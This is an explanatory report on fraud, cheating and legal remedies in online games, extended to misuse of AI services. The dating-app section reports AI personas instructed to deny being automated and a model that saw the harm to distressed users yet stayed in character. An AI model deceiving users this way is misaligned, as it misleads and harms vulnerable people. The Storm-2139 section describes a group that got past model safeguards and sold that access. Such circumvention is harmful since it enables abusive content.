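CCP lets players rob each other but not threaten real violence, as a theft in 2017 showed. A player known as The Judge stole more than 1.5 trillion ISK (over $20,000) from Circle of Two, an alliance of about 4,000 players, and sold its main space station to its enemies. The alliance's leader, gigX, threatened real violence in response. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *'You will lose both hands'*, CCP permanently banned gigX, while The Judge joined the enemy and kept playing.

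CCP has a commercial reason to tolerate thefts, because famous ones advertise the game. Guinness World Records' *Most hostile corporate takeover in Eve Online* lists a year-long infiltration that ended in 2005 with losses of about $16,000. *Currin Trading*, a memoir by a later EVE swindler, says a magazine article about that heist drew tens of thousands of new players and inspired the swindler to try something similar.

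### The failure of EBANK

EVE's players also founded banks. EBANK held 2.3 trillion ISK in deposits in June 2009, when its chief executive, Ricdic, took about 200 billion. A board member called LaVista Vista told Engadget that the other directors noticed odd transactions, phoned Ricdic about 12 hours later and confirmed the theft (*New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement*, 2009). Ricdic said the money was to pay off a house.

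Infosecurity Magazine's *Online game EVE sees virtual EBank robbed by CEO* explains that Ricdic broke CCP's terms by selling the ISK for real money, not by taking the deposits. CCP's bot purge that month targeted the same trade. CCP banned Ricdic before all the ISK was sold.

Frightened depositors then withdrew about 600 billion ISK, three times the amount stolen. LaVista Vista still called the bank "extremely sound", but in late August it froze withdrawals and stopped paying interest. *EBANK Releases Financial Statements Revealing Depth of Crisis* (Svarthol, 2009) reported assets of 884 billion ISK and liabilities of more than 1.9 trillion, so EBANK could have repaid less than half of what it owed. Everyone who had joined the run in June had got their money back in full.

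| Largest losses reported by EBANK | ISK |
|---|---|
| Default on a loan that Ricdic had arranged | 275 billion |
| Embezzlement by Ricdic | 250 billion |
| Salaries | 75 billion |
| Default on shares in a research company | 36 billion |
| Default on another loan | 35.9 billion |

EBANK lost more to one bad loan than to the theft. Its directors had spread the reserves among themselves to limit what any one of them could steal, but this did not protect against bad lending. The five losses add up to 672 billion ISK, a little over half of the 1.2 trillion deficit that EBANK announced.

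### The collapse of Ginko Financial

Second Life's currency, the Linden dollar (L$), could be openly exchanged for US dollars, at about L$270 to US$1 in 2007. Ginko Financial collected deposits through machines marked "Bank" in places where people played and gambled. Its owner, an avatar called Nicholas Portocarrero, never revealed a real name or said where the money was invested.

| Date | Daily interest | Yearly return, with interest left in the account |
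|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | 0.19% | 100% |
| February 2007 | 0.09% | 39% |
| June 2007 | 0.13% | 61% |

The lawyer Benjamin Duranske (2007), in *Law Journal Says Ginko Financial Probable Ponzi*, argued in February that there was no reason to think Ginko was anything but a Ponzi scheme. When Ginko raised its rate in June, he took the increase as a sign that it was viable for the time being. In hindsight, a pressing need for new deposits would explain the increase at least as well.

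Ginko claimed deposits of L$118 million and said it kept about 5 per cent of that, or L$5.9 million, ready for withdrawal, and sometimes less. Each depositor could take out L$300,000 a day, so 20 people withdrawing the maximum could empty the reserve in a day.

On 27 July 2007, soon after the operator, Linden Lab, had banned casinos, Ginko suspended withdrawals. It then let each depositor withdraw up to L$5,000 a day, or about $19. By 11 August it had converted every account into "perpetual bonds", which sold for a small fraction of their face value. The bonds traded only on an exchange that Ginko's former head partly owned, and he collected a fee on the trades. MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007) puts the reported losses at perhaps $700,000, citing Duranske. Stephanie Roberts, a parks employee who had earned Linden dollars by hosting a bingo-like game, lost $144.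 Others reported losing thousands.

Linden Lab at first denied responsibility and advised residents to make sure they could trust the people they dealt with. It also began suspending accounts that made suspiciously large transfers. From 22 January 2008, according to Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*, the company required anyone offering interest through an object such as a cash machine to provide proof of a government registration or a bank charter.

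Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks* says the company "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator". Removing the banks' cash machines meant it didn't have to inspect each bank's accounts. The ban should work well against banks that need to advertise, since a cash machine in a public place is easy to find, but less well against someone who promises interest in a private chat.

### Trade windows

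If two players swap goods by handing them over in turn, whoever goes second can simply leave. A trade window removes that risk by exchanging both sides' goods together. Ultima Online's *The Trade Window* describes the steps:

1. The seller drops an item on the other player's character or picks a menu command, and a window opens.
2. The buyer inspects the item, including the contents of any container, and types in the price.
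3. The buyer confirms.
4. The seller checks the price and confirms, and the trade goes through immediately.

Asheron's Call had a similar trade window, which cancelled the trade if either player walked away, entered combat or died. Microsoft's *Details of Secure Trade*, from the game's handbook, warns players not to place an item directly on another character, because that gives the item away. The same action opens the trade window in Ultima Online, so a player coming from that game could lose an item out of habit.

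A trade window ensures that players receive the goods it shows, but not that the goods are worth the price or that anyone will keep a promise. Each deposit at Ginko, for example, was a valid transfer from one resident to another. *A study on trading scams in massively multiplayer online role-playing games* (Meyer, 2011) proposed adding separate services for barter, markets and contracts. Enforced contracts might help with simple promises, but no software could make a bank repay money it no longer had.

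### Login codes and delays

A thief who has taken over an account can confirm trades as the victim, without having to deceive anyone in the trade window. After Valve let Steam users trade items, complaints about account theft rose twentyfold. By 2015 hackers were hijacking about 77,000 accounts a month, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *77,000 Steam accounts hacked each month*.

Valve already offered a free phone app that generates a short-lived code to enter along with the password, so someone who had stolen only the password couldn't log in. But SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that most users had not turned it on, so in December 2015 Valve began delaying trades from unprotected accounts. The Next Web (2015) describes the rules.

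| Account giving up the items | Delay before delivery |
|---|---|
| Has used the phone app for at least seven days and confirms trades | None |
| Unprotected, trading with a friend of at least a year | Up to one day |
| Unprotected, trading with anyone else | Up to three days |

The delay gives the owner time to notice the theft before the items are gone. The seven-day requirement presumably stops a thief from registering a new phone and trading at once. The main drawback is that honest users without a suitable phone also have to wait.

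These measures block the tricks they were built for. The evidence that they reduced fraud overall is much weaker, because Valve's figures describe the problem before the delays began. Account theft didn't disappear from games, and CCP Games' *Team Security* (2022) still listed it among the security team's regular work. *Virtual item trade scams*, based on a survey of 1,026 Danish children and young people, found victims among moderate players as well as the most active ones.

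Many of the scams that remain on Steam depend on promises or on payments that Valve doesn't handle. Bitdefender's *Steam Trades Scam* describes buyers who pay through an outside service, collect the item and then reverse the payment. Other scammers claim they can duplicate an item if the owner hands it over first. Cheaters can be victims too. *The Slippery Slope*, by Cho, Lusthaus and Flechais, cites a report by Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, on fake cheats that persuade players to lower their security settings and install malware.

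### The dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a China-based studio that had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of their users. The apps advertised their matches as entirely human. Users in the United States saw about three AI personas for every real person, with nothing to tell them apart. Users had an allowance of messages and matches and paid for more.

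The studio told the personas never to admit that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The real people were gig workers who made the live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the service look authentic. When they texted users, they tapped one of three replies suggested by a smaller model from another company. Other software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

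Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Each person received an average of up to 94 messages, or nearly seven a day. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each typing a message every minute for eight hours a day, every day.

Human scammers also work from prepared instructions. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026) analyses the manuals behind "pig butchering", a scam that combines a fake romance with a fake investment. In the dating apps, AI took over most of the work of following a script. It is less clear how much harm this caused, because Anthropic's figures cover messages and people, not money.

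Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where an AI may stay in character with the user's full knowledge. But in a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning did identify the harm, and the model stayed in character anyway. Although a single exchange couldn't prove fraud, some gave enough reason to stop or to alert an investigator.

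### Who can redesign the transaction

Valve could delay a suspicious trade and Linden Lab could remove cash machines because the goods changed hands on their own servers. Anthropic could see the messages and some of the code, but the users' payments went through other companies. App stores and payment companies are therefore better able than Anthropic to copy the games' remedies. The studio had prepared for this with apps that could send payments to outside processors and hide that option during store review. Steam's scammers similarly prefer payments that Valve can't see.

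Social platforms can act earlier, because they can stop recommending a fraudulent service even if they have no part in the payment. *“It Felt Real” Victim Perspectives on Platform Design and Longer-Running Scams* (2025) found that recommendation systems on mainstream platforms increased victims' exposure to scams. The scammers then copied trading screens and customer service chats to look like established institutions, as Ginko had done with its cash machines.

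Delays would probably help less on a dating app than on Steam. The owner of a stolen item can see that it is missing, but someone who enjoys talking to a persona may have no reason to complain within three days, or ever. Ginko's depositors likewise saw their balances grow and had little reason to complain until they tried to withdraw.

An AI provider does control what the model writes, which is one part of the deception. It could train the model to admit to being an AI whenever a user sincerely asks, even if the customer instructs it not to. That would have made these apps harder to run, though it would also sometimes interrupt people who have chosen a role-play and want it to continue. The studio could still have passed suspicious users to its gig workers, since it already knew who those users were, or moved the personas to an open-weight model.

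## Lawsuits, criminal law and cooperation between companies

A ban removes a cheater's account but leaves the seller of the cheat in business. Making or selling a cheat isn't a crime in most countries, so game companies usually have to sue the sellers.

### Copyright, circumvention and contract

A game company can sue a cheat seller for copyright infringement by arguing that the seller copied part of the game or helped players to do so, but this is difficult to argue if the cheat contains none of the game's code. The company can also use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans the sale of tools designed to get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Players who cheat also break the terms they accepted, and the seller may be liable for encouraging this breach of contract.

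A case about Glider, a bot for World of Warcraft, shows why the choice of legal argument matters. Its distributor, MDY, had re-engineered the bot to evade Warden, Blizzard's anti-cheat software (Proskauer, 2011). In December 2010 a US appeals court held that players who used Glider broke their contracts but did not infringe copyright. The court still held MDY liable under the DMCA, because Warden controlled access to the game's world.

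Blizzard then used the DMCA against Bossland, a German company that sold the World of Warcraft bot Honorbuddy. Bossland didn't defend itself in the US case, and the US District Court for the Central District of California agreed that its cheats bypassed Warden and drove honest players away, according to TorrentFreak (2017). In *Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. v. Bossland GMBH et al*, the court awarded Blizzard the legal minimum of $200 for each of 42,818 violations. Collins and colleagues write in their cheat market study that they found no successful action against cheat sellers under circumvention laws, but Blizzard's case against Bossland was one.

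Bungie, the developer of Destiny 2, won a similar judgment in May 2023 against the owner of Lavi Cheats, who lived in India and also didn't appear in court. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington held in its *Order on Plaintiff’s Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that it could hear the case partly because the website was in English and gave prices in dollars. Bungie asked for $6.7 million. Collins and colleagues report that figure as the award, but the court wrote that it would not grant the full amount.

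AimJunkies, another seller of Destiny 2 cheats, did defend itself. A judge first dismissed Bungie's copyright claim because Bungie hadn't shown that the cheat derived from its game. Bungie revised the claim, and in May 2024 a jury found AimJunkies liable, the first such verdict against a cheat maker. GamesIndustry.biz's *AimJunkies denied new trial against Bungie* reports that the judge upheld the verdict and said circumstantial evidence of copying was enough. Bungie had already won a separate arbitration over circumvention. TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reports that AimJunkies dropped its last appeal in 2025, so both awards stand.

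| Case | Basis of the sum | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard against Bossland (2017) | 42,818 violations at $200 | $8,563,600 |
| Bungie against Lavi Cheats (2023), amount requested for circumvention | 2,790 downloads, equal to $2,000 each | $5,580,000 |
| Bungie against AimJunkies, arbitration (2023) | Damages and fees | Almost $4.4 million |
| Bungie against AimJunkies, jury (2024) | The defendants' actual profits | $63,210 |

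The large sums come from the DMCA, which allows a fixed amount for each violation. At $2,000 per violation, Bossland would have owed nearly $86 million. Bungie estimated that Lavi Cheats had made a profit of between $46,000 and $579,000 from the two cheats, and asked for nearly ten times the higher figure. These sums don't measure harm, and a seller abroad who ignored the lawsuit may never pay.

European courts have been less willing to treat cheating as a copyright matter. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the values Datel's software changed in a console's memory while a Sony racing game was running are not part of the program that EU software copyright protects. Germany's Federal Supreme Court applied that ruling against Sony in July 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* notes that developers can still sue over other steps, such as the copying involved in making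 a cheat. In 2016 the German court ruled that Bossland had infringed Blizzard's copyright by using its games commercially to develop bots (Beckendorf, 2017, *Supreme Court rules on bot software*).

Blizzard also won in Germany without relying on copyright. Beckendorf (2017) explains in *Supreme Court rules on illegal sale of bot software* that the court found Bossland competed unfairly by selling bots that Blizzard's terms barred players from using.

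### What happened to the sellers

Bossland stopped selling Honorbuddy and several other bots at the end of 2017, saying that six years of litigation had left it no choice. PCGamesN noted that some of Bossland's bots for other companies' games were still active. Bossland later closed. It had lost in court in its home country as well as in the United States, which probably made the rulings harder to ignore.

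The owner of Lavi Cheats moved its Destiny 2 cheats to another website after learning of the lawsuit. When Collins and colleagues checked the sites that Bungie had sued, all were still in business, but only Ring-1 still sold a Destiny 2 cheat. Bungie had therefore won some protection for its own game, while the shops went on selling cheats for other games. That may satisfy a company that pays for a lawsuit, but it does little for players of those other games.

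AimJunkies has gone offline since that survey. The company appears to have admitted breaking the law and apologised to players in an email, though TorrentFreak couldn't verify the email. So a lawsuit can probably close a cheat shop, but this one took four years. The survey may understate the effect of legal threats, because a small seller who gave up after a lawyer's letter would leave no court judgment for researchers to find.

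### Criminal law in South Korea and China

In South Korea, people who make or distribute cheats face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, about $7,000. Collins and colleagues say the country has a law against using cheats, but *Legislation Introduced to Penalize 'Game Hack' Users*, from the government's content agency, KOCCA, says there is no legal basis for punishing users.

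Game companies sometimes get around this by accusing users of obstructing business, a general criminal offence. Lee, a reporter for Digital Today, writes that NCSoft filed complaints against about ten people who used illegal macros in Aion 2. By then the company had restricted 1.37 million accounts in the game. Krafton, the publisher of PUBG, had permanently restricted about 7.81 million accounts by November 2025. Cheating therefore remains common despite the law, though we can't tell from these totals how much there would be without it.

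The fine is also small compared with the profits. Sellers earn tens to hundreds of millions of won, according to Lee, so someone who made 200 million would lose only 5 per cent to the maximum fine. Lawmakers have proposed raising the penalties to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, and punishing people who habitually cheat. Critics consider it excessive to prosecute players, and most organised farming operations are abroad anyway.

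A July 2026 bill on private servers, which are unauthorised copies of a game's online service, would deal with offenders abroad by blocking access to their servers. The authorities could skip the usual review if a server threatened clear and irreparable harm. About 2.3 million people a year use private servers, according to Inven Global's *Democratic Party Rep. Jung Joon-ho Proposes Bill to Strengthen Penalties*.

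In cases about cheats, Chinese prosecutors use a law against providing tools for breaking into or controlling computer systems. Mondaq describes a case in which police arrested 11 people over cheats worth more than 30 million yuan. In May 2024 a court gave a man a three-year sentence with five years' probation for selling cheats that used AI (Global Times' *China’s first ‘AI cheating’ case in video games publicly adjudicated*, 2024). Two makers of cheats for the game Honor of Kings went to prison, one for a year and the other for 15 months. A customer had reported them to the police for fraud because they had promised he wouldn't get caught (SCMP's *Two men will go to prison for making Honor of Kings cheats*).

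The threat of prison didn't eliminate the market for cheats in China. *China's market for gaming cheats tops US$293mil despite crackdown* (Ye, 2020) reports that the game company Tencent estimated in 2020 that cheats there brought in more than 2 billion yuan ($293 million) a year. That is four times the highest estimate for the 80 mostly Western sites in the Birmingham survey. But the comparison doesn't show that criminal law fails, because Tencent's figure includes mobile games and the company has an interest in making the problem look large.

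### Microsoft against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 combined the arguments used against cheat sellers with laws against hacking. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft says the group collected customers' login details that had leaked online and used them to reach its hosted OpenAI models. The group then got around the safeguards and sold access, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. Storm-2139 therefore resold access but was also something like a cheat shop, because its buyers were paying to get past the safeguards.

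Microsoft sued in Virginia in December 2024, before it could name any defendants. Its complaint alleged circumvention under the DMCA and interference with contracts, as well as computer fraud and racketeering. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. Some suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

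The seizure probably did more than a large award of damages could have. It interrupted the business immediately and produced new information, whereas Bungie needed years to get a final result against AimJunkies. But the group could still set up another website, and customers who already had its software could keep it.

### The accusation over distillation

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

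They were right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation "widely used and legitimate" and says AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the fraudulent accounts, and to competitors using its answers in breach of its terms and regional restrictions.

A lawsuit would have to focus on how the companies got the answers, because US copyright law generally requires a human author and so offers little protection for text that Claude wrote. A breach of contract is easier to argue, but a developer that bought its answers from a reseller could say it had never agreed to Anthropic's terms. False identities and stolen cards are criminal matters, but if the reseller used them, a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew.

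Anthropic might have enough evidence to connect some developers with the accounts. It says, for example, that data attached to requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But a defendant could demand to know how Anthropic identified the accounts, and other resellers would learn from the answer. A company that sues over a cheat faces the same risk if its case depends on secret detection methods.

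The agencies' accusation is not a court finding, and people disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### When the misuse is already a crime

Hacking and extortion are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, so police don't need a law on AI misuse to detain suspects. In October 2026 South Korean police announced that they had broken up a group suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal information from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals. They detained the alleged ringleader. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group used AI tools against 60 of its targets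 and demanded a total of 360 million won from 38 victims.

This is an important advantage over the fight against cheats, because police can search homes and make arrests, while Bungie could only ask a court for money and an order to stop. But the thefts had gone on for about a year even though the suspects were within reach of the Korean police.

Hackers who work for a government are much harder to arrest. If the suspected link between the Russian state and GTG-20006, the group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware, is real, Russia is unlikely to hand over the group's members. Courts can still authorise action against equipment that such groups use in other countries. In October 2024 Microsoft and the US Justice Department seized more than 100 internet domains used by Star Blizzard, another group linked to Russia. The hackers could register new domains, much as banned cheaters can open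 new accounts.

Chinese AI developers are more exposed to US lawsuits than intelligence officers are, because many of them want foreign customers and investors. Alibaba's shares, for instance, trade in New York. A US court could make it expensive for such a company to ignore a judgment, but someone would first have to prove the case.

### Sharing information about offenders

Game companies cooperate partly by using the same anti-cheat software. When the makers of Easy Anti-Cheat learn to recognise a new cheat, they can detect it in several companies' games. Companies also sue together, as Riot and Bungie did in 2021 against the cheat seller GatorCheats. In 2022 Riot and Ubisoft began a project to pool chat logs, with personal details removed, so that both could train better software for detecting abuse.

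AI providers have a stronger need to share information, because resellers spread their accounts over several services. Suppose a reseller uses one payment card for three accounts at each of ten providers. Three accounts may not look suspicious to any one provider, but all 30 together would. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators, which can include network addresses, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models.

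Antitrust law limits this cooperation, because competitors may not use it to fix prices or agree to shut out a rival. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, since the information is usually technical and has little to do with prices. Distillation is a more delicate case than malware because the suspected offenders are competitors. If American providers jointly refused to serve a Chinese developer, they could be protecting their models and weakening a rival at the same time. It is safer for them to exchange evidence and let each company decide for itself whom to ban.

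Privacy law restricts what companies can share with each other. In the EU, a network address can count as personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for sharing it. Preventing fraud can be a legal ground, but only for the data needed to prevent it. Sharing a list of payment cards used by a reseller is much easier to justify than sharing customers' conversations, which may include private questions from people who only bought cheap access.

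Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans 1,000 people and four others copy its list, there are 5,000 wrongful bans based on one provider's evidence, and each person has to appeal to five companies. Providers can reduce this risk by checking their own records before they act, as with any outside report, and by telling the others when they reverse a ban.
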